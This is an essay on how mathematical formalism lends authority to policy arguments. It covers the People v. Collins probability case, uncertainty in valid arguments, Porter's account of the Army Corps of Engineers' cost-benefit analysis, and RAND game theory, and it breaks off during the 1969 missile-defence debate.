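# Mathematical formalism as a source of authority in policy arguments, from cost-benefit analysis and game theory to AI risk

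## What a theorem proves and what a policy claim needs

Mathematical formalism is argument in mathematical notation. It includes axioms and theorems, models of markets or wars, computed probabilities, and payoff tables, which show what each player in a game gets for each combination of choices. Over the past century, officials and their advisers have increasingly used it to justify decisions. Engineers and economists defend dams and safety rules with cost-benefit analysis, which expresses a project's good and bad effects as sums of money and compares the totals. Cold War strategists drew on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. More recently, some researchers who fear that advanced AI could escape human control have argued from both theorems about rational agents and numerical probabilities of catastrophe.

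Mathematics is appealing in policy debates partly because nobody who has followed a correct proof can reasonably dispute the theorem, while almost everything else in those debates is open to dispute. But a theorem is certain only given its axioms, and the particular river, rival state or computer program a policy concerns may not fit them at all. Historians, sociologists, psychologists and philosophers have all studied how a theorem's certainty can make the policy claim it accompanies seem more certain.

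### Axioms, models and bridge assumptions

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians adopt without proof as a starting point. A theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms by logic alone, and a proof sets out the steps. One axiom of geometry, for example, is that exactly one straight line passes through any two points. People once took this as an obvious truth about lines. On the modern view, which David Hilbert worked out in 1899, "point" and "line" are placeholders for anything that satisfies the axioms.

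Einstein (1921) concluded in *Geometry and Experience*, a lecture to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, that "as far as the propositions of mathematics refer to reality, they are not certain", and that the certain ones do not refer to reality. He said we can learn about real rods and rulers from geometry only if we add the proposition that solid bodies fit together as Euclid's ideal bodies do. With that addition, geometry becomes a branch of physics, and measurements can refute it. Einstein's theory of relativity depended on treating geometry this way. In a rotating frame of reference, moving rods contract, and their arrangements no longer obey Euclid's rules. Euclid's theorems still follow from his axioms, but the added proposition about solid bodies is false in that frame.

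A model is a simplified situation that its maker describes in symbols and assumptions. A theorem about the model is true of anything that fits that description exactly. A policy claim based on the theorem also needs a bridge assumption, the claim that a symbol in the model stands for a particular thing in the world, which no proof can establish.

In physics, the evidence that mathematics describes real objects is often very good. Einstein's practical geometry requires that two lengths which are equal once stay equal always and everywhere, and he stated a corresponding condition for clocks. The sharp lines in atomic spectra support the clock condition, because they show that atoms of the same element vibrate at frequencies that match more exactly than they would if the condition failed. Critics pointed out that no real body is perfectly rigid, but Einstein replied that an experimenter can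 fix a measuring rod's physical state well enough for it to stand in for a rigid one.

Experience tests geometry and physical law together, a point Einstein took from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. Anyone determined to keep Euclidean geometry can therefore always do so by changing the physics. Defenders of a policy model can likewise keep it when its forecast fails by saying that somebody matched the symbols to the wrong things. That is sometimes true, but it can also be an excuse.

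### From axioms to a recommendation

A formal argument for a policy goes from axioms to a theorem, from the theorem to a claim about the world, and from that claim to a recommendation. The proof covers only the first step. The second step needs assumptions that connect the theorem to the world, and the third needs values and some view of the alternatives.

A robbery trial illustrates the whole chain. In 1964 somebody knocked down Juanita Brooks in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. A witness saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and mustache. The prosecutor had a mathematics instructor explain the product rule, under which the chance that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate chances. For example, the chance of rolling two twos with a die is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. The rule is a theorem, and the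 instructor stated it correctly. The prosecutor then supplied his own probabilities for six traits, including one in ten for a partly yellow car and one in four for a man with a mustache, and got one chance in 12 million that a couple would have them all. The jury convicted Malcolm and Janet Collins.

Malcolm appealed, and the California Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968). The judges found no evidence for any of the six figures, and the instructor had admitted that he could not say how common yellow cars were. Nor had anyone shown that the traits were independent, and they plainly overlap, since most men with beards also have mustaches. The judges' deeper objection was that even a correct figure of one in 12 million would measure only how rare such couples are. It would not establish whether the witnesses had seen accurately or which such couple was guilty.

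The judges made the last point with the prosecutor's own number. Suppose about 12 million couples could have been at the scene and each has one chance in 12 million of matching. The chance that at least one couple matches is then about 0.63, and the chance that two or more match is about 0.26. Given that the witnesses saw one matching couple, the chance that another exists is 0.26/0.63, or over 40 percent. The judges also described the jurors as "unduly impressed by the mystique of the mathematical demonstration", but they inferred this and cited no juror.

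### How much certainty reaches the conclusion

Suppose the proof is valid and the bridge assumptions are fairly good. In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) asks how confident someone should be in a valid argument's conclusion when they believe the premises but are not sure of them. If a theorem has five conditions, and each independently holds of the world with probability 0.9, then all five hold with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The argument therefore guarantees its conclusion a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of only about 0.59.

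Independence is itself an assumption, as the Collins case showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a bound that doesn't require it: the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If five premises each have an uncertainty of 0.1, the sum is 0.5, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5 however the premises are related. If the premises are either all true or all false, that minimum rises to 0.9.

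| Conditions, each with probability 0.9 | Guarantee if independent | Guarantee with no assumption about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0 |

These figures are lower bounds on the probability of the conclusion. A conclusion can be true for reasons unrelated to the argument, so refuting one condition removes a reason to believe it but doesn't show that it is false. Dropping conditions that the proof never uses raises the lower bound. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the four premises have uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, so the conclusion can have an uncertainty of up to 9/11. The conclusion follows without the last premise, and leaving it out reduces that limit to 5/11. Proving an old theorem from fewer assumptions is therefore useful for policy as well as for mathematics.

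The calculation is harder when a condition is known to be false. No person is perfectly rational and no market is perfectly competitive, so the probability that such a condition holds exactly is zero. The policy claim then depends on whether the conclusion still holds when the condition is only approximately true, which the original proof does not establish. Showing that it does requires either a second theorem that assumes only the approximate condition or empirical evidence.

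### Expected utility, and what notation is good for

The expected utility of an act A is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o). Here P(o) is the probability of outcome o if one does A, and U(o) is a number for how much one values o. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Here are the encyclopedia's two sets of values, as if they belonged to two walkers.

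| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First walker takes umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First walker leaves it | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second walker takes umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second walker leaves it | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

The first walker should take the umbrella and the second should leave it, even though they agree on the forecast and rank the outcomes in the same order: dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet. They differ in how bad they think a soaking is compared with the nuisance of carrying an umbrella, though without working out the numbers they might have argued about the weather instead. A little algebra shows that the first walker should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 1/2 and the second only when it is above 2/3. Today's forecast falls in between.

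The best thing about formal argument in politics is that it lets opponents find out what they disagree about. Notation also makes contradictions easier to find. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities must add up to 1. An official who says the only possible outcomes are a mild, a moderate or a severe flood, and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, has made a mistake that anyone can find by adding. The mistake would probably have survived if the official had written "even odds", "quite likely" and "a real chance".

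Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, thought that the empirical sciences use logic almost entirely for this kind of criticism. If a valid deduction has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false. In the appendix to the Collins opinion, the judges refuted the prosecutor this way, using his own number and the same rule of multiplication.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the expected utility rule from axioms about consistent preference, some of which philosophers dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but it faces challenges over infinite value, goods that nobody can compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. If utilities measure one person's preferences, nothing in the theory makes Alice's 10 equal to Bob's 10, so a public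 agency that adds up a whole population's utilities has to bring in a common scale from outside the theory.

The mathematician Jacob Schwartz took a darker view of notation in his 1962 essay "The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics on Science", long extracts of which David Glasner reprinted in Uneasy Money's *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind* (2019). Physicists, Schwartz wrote, know that the textbook equation for the hydrogen atom leaves out spin and much else, and they discount it accordingly. He thought mathematicians lack this habit and will elaborate any idea, however silly, and that "an absurdity in uniform is far more persuasive than an absurdity unclad." He quoted John Maynard Keynes, who observed that a writer can keep the necessary reservations in mind in ordinary prose, but not through several pages of algebra that set the awkward terms to zero. Schwartz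 was drawing on long experience and offered no experiment. His complaint is compatible with the umbrella example, because writing an assumption down exposes it only to readers who look at the assumptions.

### Evidence, authority and the audience

Evidence is a reason to believe a claim, whereas authority is a reason to defer to the person or method behind it. A proof is evidence for someone who can follow it. Everyone else knows only that a mathematician claims to have a proof, and must decide how much weight to give that claim. The philosopher Crimmins (2006) says that if the speaker is sincere, the key question is whether they have a reliable method.

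Mathematicians themselves sometimes cite published results without checking the proofs, and Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) call this knowledge by testimony. Peer review of those proofs is less thorough than outsiders may imagine. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), which draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, reports that referees seldom read a paper line by line. They check the places where a proof of that kind is likely to break. Often there is only one referee, and editors accept that some errors get through. Mathematicians come to trust a result as others use it. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, 2020) reports that many mathematicians will not build on a proof they have not checked until several experts say they have checked it. The paper argues that this is sensible because different experts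 check in different ways and so catch different errors.

So outsiders can reasonably accept a theorem on trust when several competent people have checked it independently and others have used it without trouble. A new theorem in an advocate's own paper has not yet met that standard. Even for the best-checked theorem, that trust should extend only to the claim that the theorem follows from its axioms. Checking a proof, by hand or by computer, gives no special knowledge of whether a given river or government fits the axioms. For that, a reader needs evidence from hydrologists or political scientists.

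The audiences for formal policy arguments are mainly legislators, government agencies and grantmakers. Few of them can check a proof, and most of those who can would lack the time. Two specialist referees spent a whole summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, emailing him questions daily. There is some direct evidence about legislators, though on much simpler mathematics. The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports a poll of 101 British members of parliament in late 2021 and early 2022. When asked the probability of getting two heads in two coin tosses, 52 percent correctly answered 25 percent, up from 40 percent ten years earlier. The public did worse, with one in four of 2,001 adults answering correctly in the Society's *Heads or tails*.

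Another question in the MPs' poll is more relevant to policy. It described a virus test that wrongly gives a positive result to one in 1,000 uninfected people, and asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the virus. Nobody can say without knowing, among other things, how common the virus is, but only 16 percent of the MPs answered that there was not enough information. Readers need the same ability to spot a missing premise in order to notice a missing bridge assumption, and it takes no advanced mathematics.

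Agencies are better placed to check a formal argument, since they can hire analysts. But the official who signs the decision still has to take the analyst's word, and so do the legislators and citizens who review it. The historian Theodore Porter argues that agencies turn to calculation largely because such outsiders distrust their judgement. Grantmakers may have technical training but not know the field a proposal's theorem comes from. People in these positions have to go by things such as how plausible the assumptions sound in plain words, the author's reputation, or the mere fact that there is a theorem. Which parts of a formal argument persuade them, and do those parts justify its conclusion?

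## Numbers in place of trust: Porter's account of cost-benefit analysis

People who cannot check a calculation may still accept it if they believe nobody was free to fiddle the result. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter traced much of modern quantification to this belief. He argued that officials and professionals adopt strict rules of calculation when outsiders distrust them and they lack the power to insist on their own judgement. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter partly accepts the more usual explanation, that people copied physicists after seeing how well numbers worked in physics, but he thinks social scientists were also behaving like accountants. One edition of the American psychologists' publication manual included an instruction to treat the result of a statistical test "like an income tax return".

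Porter calls the ideal behind such rules mechanical objectivity: relying on explicit rules and calculation so that a decision does not seem to depend on anyone's personal judgement. An engineer who says he has built canals for thirty years and this one is worth building is asking people to trust him. If he follows a published manual and multiplies the expected tons of freight by the saving per ton, he can say that anyone else would have got the same answer. In Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter said people hope that any two experts would arrive at the same cost-benefit figure.

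Agreement of this kind is different from accuracy. Two surveyors who use the same badly made tape will agree about the length of a field, and both will be wrong. Porter uses "objective" to mean the opposite of "subjective", not "true". A fixed rule limits the bias and self-interest of whoever does the calculation, but a mistake in the rule affects every result.

Porter uses income tax to show why people accept crude rules anyway. If the tax authority asked everyone to contribute a fair share, people would dwell on their hardships and on the good they already do. With a detailed code, accountants look for loopholes, the authority writes regulations to close them, and the accountants start again. Wise officials could instead tell each citizen what to pay. They might do better than the code, but their decisions would vary from place to place, and citizens would soon suspect them of abusing their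 power.

### The Army Corps of Engineers

Porter's longest case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, the branch of the army that builds dams, levees and waterways. According to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, outsiders in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little reason to standardise its methods. The congressmen on the committees that oversaw the Corps were eager to win projects for their own districts and seldom checked the arithmetic closely.

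In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study the country's major river basins. According to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), the resulting studies, known as the 308 reports, included some benefit and cost figures, which the Corps used to impose discipline on its growing programmes. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise construction. The National Academies quote Porter's description of the act as a heroic effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". Similar requirements for navigation and irrigation projects followed within a few years.

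The act counted benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue", so a dollar gained by a rich landowner weighed as much as a dollar gained by a tenant. Congress made this value judgement before any engineer started to calculate.

Porter thinks the 1936 act changed little by itself. The Depression-era programmes were much larger than earlier ones, and the extra money attracted stronger opponents, who could now attack a project in the language of the law. Utility companies, which regarded electricity from public dams as creeping socialism, argued publicly that the Corps had exaggerated the value of its power by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railway companies, which stood to lose freight to canals, said that sheltered bureaucrats did not understand shippers. Both sent representatives to the congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain its sampling methods, traffic forecasts,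 estimates of shippers' savings, and assumptions about interest rates.

The choice of discount rate alone can decide whether a project passes a cost-benefit test. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce future benefits to compare them with money spent today. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and brings benefits of $6 million a year for 50 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, those benefits are worth about $154 million today, and the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.54. At 5 percent the ratio is 1.10, and at 7 percent it is 0.83. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2016) describes the uncertain funding prospects of projects that Congress had authorised but that fell short of the executive branch's threshold at a 7 percent rate.

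The utilities and railways won few of these fights, but Porter says that after their questions the Corps found it very difficult to defend decisions that rested on its own discretion. He returned to the episode when the book was reissued, in an essay also titled *Trust in Numbers*. He writes that the engineers took up cost-benefit calculation reluctantly. They already had definite ideas about which rivers suited a dam or a canal, and they had always settled plans through political negotiation. When critics challenged this, the engineers responded with "the pose that it was all a matter of calculation". Their opponents then held them to that claim in hearings and in court, so the engineers had to turn makeshift sums into formal ones.

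### The Kings River dam

A fight between government agencies did more to standardise cost-benefit analysis than the railways did. The Corps was responsible for navigation and flood control, while the Bureau of Reclamation built irrigation dams in the dry western states. A large dam can do both jobs, and both agencies wanted to build one on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive said that the project should go to one or the other depending on whether irrigation or flood control provided more of its benefits. Each agency had its own way of measuring benefits, and Porter reports that their results contradicted each other.

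An invented example shows how that can happen without any mistake in arithmetic. Suppose a dam would bring $10 million in benefits: $4 million from protecting existing farms and towns from floods, $3 million from watering dry fields, and $3 million from new crops on land that farmers can use only if the dam both holds back the spring floods and supplies water in summer. An analyst who credits the new crops to flood control gets $7 million for flood control and $3 million for irrigation, so the dam goes to the Corps. One who credits them to irrigation gets $6 million for irrigation and $4 million for flood control, so it goes to the Bureau. The analysts agree on the total and on the ratio of benefits to costs, but they classify the new crops differently, and neither measuring the river nor doing more arithmetic can settle which of them is right. In the terms of the previous section, each has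 made a different bridge assumption about what "irrigation benefit" stands for.

The label mattered outside the two agencies because reclamation law let each owner buy the Bureau's water for no more than 160 acres, which gave large landowners reason to prefer the Corps. Jerome Ravetz says in *In Numbers We Trust*, his review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, that small and large farmers, whose interests competed, manipulated the agencies' analyses. Local parties also commissioned their own analyses. J.B. Benedict and J.B. Lippincott reviewed both agencies' reports for a local canal company in June 1940, according to an archive list at UC Riverside. In *Kings River project in California* (1940), the President of the United States forwarded a supplemental National Resources Planning Board report on the two studies.

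The extra analysis did not produce agreement. Congress backed the Corps and President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and Porter describes the planning as "completely out of control" by 1940. In 1944 Congress authorised the Corps to build the dam at Pine Flat. The president later directed the Secretary of the Interior to negotiate with farmers over what they would repay for irrigation water, which gave Interior a part in the project. Porter says the open political fight lasted more than ten years. A speaker in *Water Resources People and Issues*, a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history, cites the clash as an example of "great abuses" in the federal water programmes.

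Officials concluded that only uniform methods would prevent another such fight. The agencies tried to negotiate common rules and failed, then looked to economic theory for a justification that none of them could dismiss as a rival's habit. The Bureau of the Budget, which supervised federal spending for the president, promoted the work, as the courts did later. The agencies increasingly hired academic economists to apply the methods. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, stresses that engineers were practising cost-benefit analysis before economists joined in. Economic principles were added later to remedy distrust between the agencies.

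Uniform methods have not always calmed disputes over rivers. In the Chehalis Basin in Washington state, people have fought over water policy for more than a century. An analysis of flood control there from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, finds that cost-benefit analysis added to the deadlock instead of relieving it. The Cato analysis presents the Chehalis as typical, but a single basin cannot show how often this happens.

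### Professions that kept their discretion

If weakness drives people to fixed rules, stronger professions should be able to refuse them. Porter's French example is the corps of state engineers who planned the country's roads, bridges and railways. They knew how to calculate, and in 1844, nearly a century before the American flood act, Jules Dupuit had already worked on how to decide whether a bridge was worth building. Like the Army engineers, the French engineers came under pressure to replace expert judgement with rules that anyone could apply. According to Rob Hagendijk's long review, Porter attributes their success in resisting this pressure to their position as an elite within a centralised state. American officials had less protection. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* makes the same comparison and adds that numbers were convenient for the Army Corps to show other agencies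 or elected politicians who questioned it.

British actuaries, who calculate insurance premiums and reserves, also resisted uniform rules. In the nineteenth century, after several insurers had collected premiums and then collapsed, members of parliament wanted a test to distinguish sound companies from unsound ones. The leading actuaries replied that no formula could do this and that uniform rules might yield "uniform errors". One of them, Charles Ansell, feared that the post of government actuary would go to a gifted young mathematician just out of university who knew nothing about the business. The blog Surfing Complexity reproduces the passage from Porter's book. Ansell had a serious point about bridge assumptions, but he was also defending his profession's independence. The actuaries also argued that too much openness would alarm the public, a view that suited an industry with recent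 scandals.

American accountants made similar arguments in the 1920s and 1930s and lost. Their leaders said that accounts always need interpretation and that investors would do better to rely on professional judgement. As late as 1941 the accountant Walter Wilcox warned that costs "give a false impression of accuracy". Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard categories. The profession set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, from dictating the rules.

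The accountants had a good case on the narrow question of what the numbers meant. Porter notes that legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading and that an auditor's opinion of a firm's soundness would often help investors. Auditors seldom publish one because announcing that a client is nearly bankrupt is awkward, investors may sue over a favourable opinion that turns out to be wrong, and regulators prefer standard categories. The public therefore gets figures that are easy to compare and defend, though a frank opinion might be more informative.

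### Close-knit sciences and suspected ones

Porter finds the same pattern inside science in his last chapter, on high-energy physicists, who study the smallest particles of matter. They know a great deal about one another's reliability, and according to Ravetz's review they depend on this "personal knowledge" more than on formal refereeing. Technicians and junior staff still do highly disciplined measurement, but leading researchers use informal judgement to decide whose results to believe.

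Porter says that social and biological scientists were the first to adopt statistical tests, which did not spread outwards from physics. Within psychology, two of the earliest fields to use them were parapsychology, which studied claims such as telepathy and had to overcome intense suspicion, and educational psychology, where test scores helped principals assert authority over teachers. In medicine, statistical trials gave drug regulators a way to overrule doctors without appearing arbitrary. Porter compares weak disciplines to societies of strangers, who make formal rules because they can't settle differences informally.

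The rules these fields adopted were less settled than they looked, because statisticians disagreed about them, often bitterly. Ronald Fisher's approach to testing competed with that of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, and later the Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, criticised the established methods. Psychologists and sociologists then wrote textbooks that blended several approaches and presented the mixture as "statistics". Students learned that there was one correct way to analyse data and that departing from it was sloppy or dishonest. Outsiders who trusted the method because it left no room for choice did not know that the textbook writers had already chosen among disputed approaches.

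Physicists also have a strict convention of not announcing a new particle until the signal is five standard deviations above what chance would produce, a far tougher test than psychologists use. They do this partly because they search through so much data that chance alone will produce some strong-looking signals. This doesn't refute Porter, whose claim is about how much of a field's trust depends on formal rules, but it shows that a field can adopt a demanding numerical rule for reasons other than a hostile public.

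### How far the cases support the prediction

Porter's account implies that people will use formal argument most when they have the least standing before a sceptical audience. This requires both that the audience doubt the experts and that the experts be unable to dismiss its questions. Victorian actuaries faced such doubt but were able to dismiss the questions.

The Corps provides some of the best evidence, because it did the same sort of work before and after the attacks began. Its methods were loose while Congress trusted it and became rigid once powerful rivals questioned them. But between 1936 and 1940 the Corps acquired a legal requirement, a much bigger budget and a set of determined opponents, and any of these might have led to more careful accounting. The Corps had devoted supporters in Congress and won most of its battles, so it was not weak in the ordinary sense, but it lacked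 the freedom to make decisions without explaining them.

The argument also risks being circular. Porter writes that accountants' close identification with numbers is "a sign that this is a relatively weak profession". If we infer a group's weakness from its use of numbers, we cannot then use that group as evidence that weakness causes people to use numbers. A fair test needs a separate measure of standing, such as whether courts accept a profession's unexplained opinion or whether its members hold high office. The French case nearly meets this requirement, since anyone could see the engineers' place in the state. But France and the United States differ in many other ways, and Porter chose his cases for their historical interest, so we cannot infer from them how often the pattern holds.

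Even a well-supported account of why people calculate doesn't show whether they calculate correctly, and an agency's standing doesn't show whether its figures are good. Porter writes that modern methods of quantification are not "evil or false", and in the later essay he says his aim is "not to condemn calculation". Christianity Today's *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (1997) quotes a passage in which he supposes, for the sake of argument, that science can yield true knowledge, and then insists that it must do so through social processes. Anyone who learns that a group turned to mathematics because nobody trusted the group still has to examine the bridge assumptions.

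### Objections from reviewers

The book had received more than 40 reviews by the time Hagendijk wrote. He reports that many reviewers liked it and some despised it.

In *Why Does a Public that Hates Numbers Put Up with So Many*, the mathematician Philip Davis (1999) finds an apparent contradiction in Porter, who says that the drive to replace judgement with rules "reflects weakness and vulnerability" but also calls numbers one of the "most pervasive forms of power in democracies". Porter's 1996 article contains a reasonable answer. He says economists get to work close to political decisions because others assume that they merely follow rules, and that showing they acted creatively is a damning criticism. They keep their influence as long as they don't appear to influence the result. The people who gain most may also be different from the people who do the calculations. For example, standard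 trials strengthened drug regulators at the expense of doctors, and standard tests strengthened school administrators at the expense of teachers.

Davis also doubts that the losses outweigh the gains. He agrees that officials can hide behind numbers to avoid responsibility, but he asks whether we haven't benefited overall from treating patients and problems in the abstract. He believes that mathematics brings us as close to objectivity as people can get.

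Some readers take Porter to prefer expert judgement to rules. Surfing Complexity, for example, describes him as sceptical that we are better off when we replace judgement with rules. He is more balanced in his interview with Triple Canopy, where he imagines a welfare office in which a few officials hand out money according to their own sense of who needs it. They may well favour people close to them, and the system would be especially bad for anyone seen as different, even if no official meant any harm. He would let professional discretion temper the rules. Ravetz gives a British example of what can go wrong without rules, blaming the mad cow epidemic largely on a complacent government that had not even created a database of affected herds.

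Ravetz admired the book and mainly worries about the quality of the numbers. He argues that when analysts conceal how uncertain their inputs are, the output becomes meaningless, and people who believe it are practising a kind of pseudo-science. He cites the calculations that supported the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. He thinks openness can solve the problem, because environmental risk assessment has grown stronger now that assessors argue in public about the values and assumptions in their figures.

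This is harder to reconcile with Porter's history than Ravetz suggests. The Corps's opponents were also arguing about assumptions in public, and officials responded by trying to remove discretion from the method. Whether candour strengthens a field probably depends on who is listening. People who want to understand a decision can use an honest range of estimates, but a rival who wants to stop the project will quote the worst end of it. Porter similarly observes in his later essay that during a heated controversy, even admired experts may put the complications aside and follow a simple rule, so that nobody can accuse them of steering the analysis towards the answer they wanted.

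Porter's cases mostly concern people who took up calculation while under attack. We can learn less from them about mathematicians with a generous patron, such as the game theorists whom the US Air Force supported at the RAND Corporation.

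## Military patronage and the standing of game theory at RAND

The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in 1946 to keep scientists working on military problems in peacetime. Two years later it became an independent non-profit corporation in Santa Monica, California, with the new US Air Force as its main customer. The Corps of Engineers had to defend its calculations against railways and utility companies, but RAND's analysts worked mostly for a patron who wanted their help, and much of what they wrote was secret.

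A military patron can raise the standing of a mathematical field before anyone has shown that its results apply to the patron's problems. The patron's money attracts good mathematicians. Outsiders who see generals paying for the work may assume it helps win wars, and secrecy keeps them from finding out whether it does.

### Theorems and contracts

Game theory was one of the fields RAND supported. John von Neumann, who had launched it with Oskar Morgenstern in a 1944 book, advised RAND, but the field's best-known theorems were proved elsewhere. In 1928, von Neumann proved the central result about two players with opposed interests. John Nash was a student at Princeton when he proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, a combination of strategies, possibly random, from which no player gains by switching alone. He published the proof in 1950 and then spent several summers at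 RAND.

Mathematicians at RAND, including David Blackwell, worked on duels. In the simplest kind, two gunners with one bullet each walk towards each other. They are equally good shots, their aim improves as the distance shrinks, and each can hear the other fire. A gunner who fires when his chance of hitting is *a* wins with probability *a*, because if he misses, his opponent can walk up and shoot him at point-blank range. If he lets his opponent fire first from that distance, he wins with probability 1 − *a*. So he should hold his fire until *a* reaches 1/2 and then shoot. This result is certain for these gunners, but before a fighter pilot can use it, somebody has to establish that both pilots know the chance of a hit at every distance, that each has one shot, and that neither would rather turn back.

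In *Machine Dreams* (2002), the historian of economics Philip Mirowski argues that military sponsorship changed economics. He centres the story on von Neumann and traces the links between RAND and the Cowles Commission, an institute for mathematical economics then in Chicago. He infers from documented contracts and consultancies that the sponsors' needs helped shape what economists meant by a rational person, and that Nash's equilibrium, in which each player reasons alone and trusts nobody, suited people planning for nuclear war.

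It is plausible that military patronage shaped game theory and its standing, but a contract shows only who paid, not what the same mathematicians would have done with a different patron. Nash had already proved his theorem when RAND hired him. The timing also fits poorly, since most economists made little use of game theory until the 1970s, long after the Air Force had begun paying for it.

Paul Erickson's *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015) gives a looser account, in which game theory is a shared language. Military analysts, psychologists and biologists all borrowed its tables and its vocabulary of strategies and payoffs, though they often disagreed about what counted as a solution. The most widely used example was the prisoner's dilemma, which two RAND mathematicians devised in 1950. Air Force money helped the language spread, but no patron controlled what people said in it. This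 account helps explain how biologists could apply the theory to animals that don't reason. It also suggests how a policy essay can borrow authority from mathematics, by using a word like "equilibrium" without the conditions that gave it a definite meaning in a proof.

### The bomber-basing study

The RAND work that reached officials was mostly systems analysis, which compares weapons or policies by computed cost and effectiveness and seldom uses a theorem. The best-known example is a study led by Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who joined RAND as a consultant in 1951. The Air Force wanted advice on where to put overseas bases for its bombers. Wohlstetter and three colleagues compared four ways of getting bombers to Soviet targets: from bases near the Soviet Union, from overseas bases further back, from the United States with refuelling in the air, and from the United States with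 a refuelling stop on the ground overseas.

The team counted the bombers that a surprise attack would destroy on the ground as well as the cost of building bases and flying the missions. The fourth system came out best. Their report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), was classified, and Air Force officers heard the argument mainly in briefings. Like game theorists, the team asked how the enemy would respond, but chess players do that too, and the recommendation did not depend on any equilibrium theorem.

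In 1959 Wohlstetter took the argument about vulnerability to the public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", published in *Foreign Affairs*. The biochemist and government adviser Paul Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, recalls its claim that a stable nuclear equilibrium takes "great ingenuity" to devise. The British physicist Patrick Blackett replied that the balance was not so delicate. He warned that people might later use the same arguments to prove it unstable again, however much the weapons improved.

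Doty also explains why calculations about nuclear war deserved less trust than the wartime work that had made such analysis respectable. Operational research developed during the Second World War, when analysts could use battle data, such as where and when bombs fell in a target area, to narrow the uncertainty in their assumptions. Nobody had fought a war between nuclear powers, so analysts used assumptions in place of data, often calling them data, and faster computers let them produce ever more elaborate numbers. Doty thought these numbers had some value in designing and planning weapons, but that the decision to build a system had to rest on judgement.

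### The 1969 fight over missile defence

Wohlstetter's most public calculation concerned an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which would shoot down incoming missiles. In 1959 Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy made the US Army responsible for missile defence, and the army developed and tested one system after another. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson assembled every past and current presidential science adviser and director of defence research, and asked them whether a country-wide defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should deploy it. According to Doty, they all said no. That September Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara nevertheless announced Sentinel, a lighter system to protect the country from a hypothetical Chinese attack.

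Then the army began to acquire land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities, and residents protested. On 14 March 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard. Safeguard used essentially the same equipment, but its main purpose was to protect Minuteman, the American force of about 1,000 land-based missiles in silos. This had previously been a little-mentioned option, according to *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, a lobby that opposed Safeguard. The calculations about Minuteman therefore had to justify a weapon that preceded them.

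The most important questions for the Senate were whether Minuteman was in danger and whether Safeguard would protect it. Supporters of Safeguard concentrated on the danger. Opponents mostly agreed that Minuteman would eventually become vulnerable, but pointed out that submarines and bombers could still devastate the Soviet Union. They also argued that Safeguard would do little to protect the missiles.

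The danger came from a large Soviet missile called the SS-9. The administration supposed that each SS-9 would carry three separately aimed five-megaton warheads, and that the Soviet Union would build 50 of these missiles a year and have 420 by the mid-1970s. The Federation says the resulting 1,260 warheads were still too few to justify starting on Safeguard at once. In April Wohlstetter testified that the Soviet Union might hit more targets with the same warheads by reprogramming, which means detecting which missiles have failed and re-aiming spare ones at the targets they missed.

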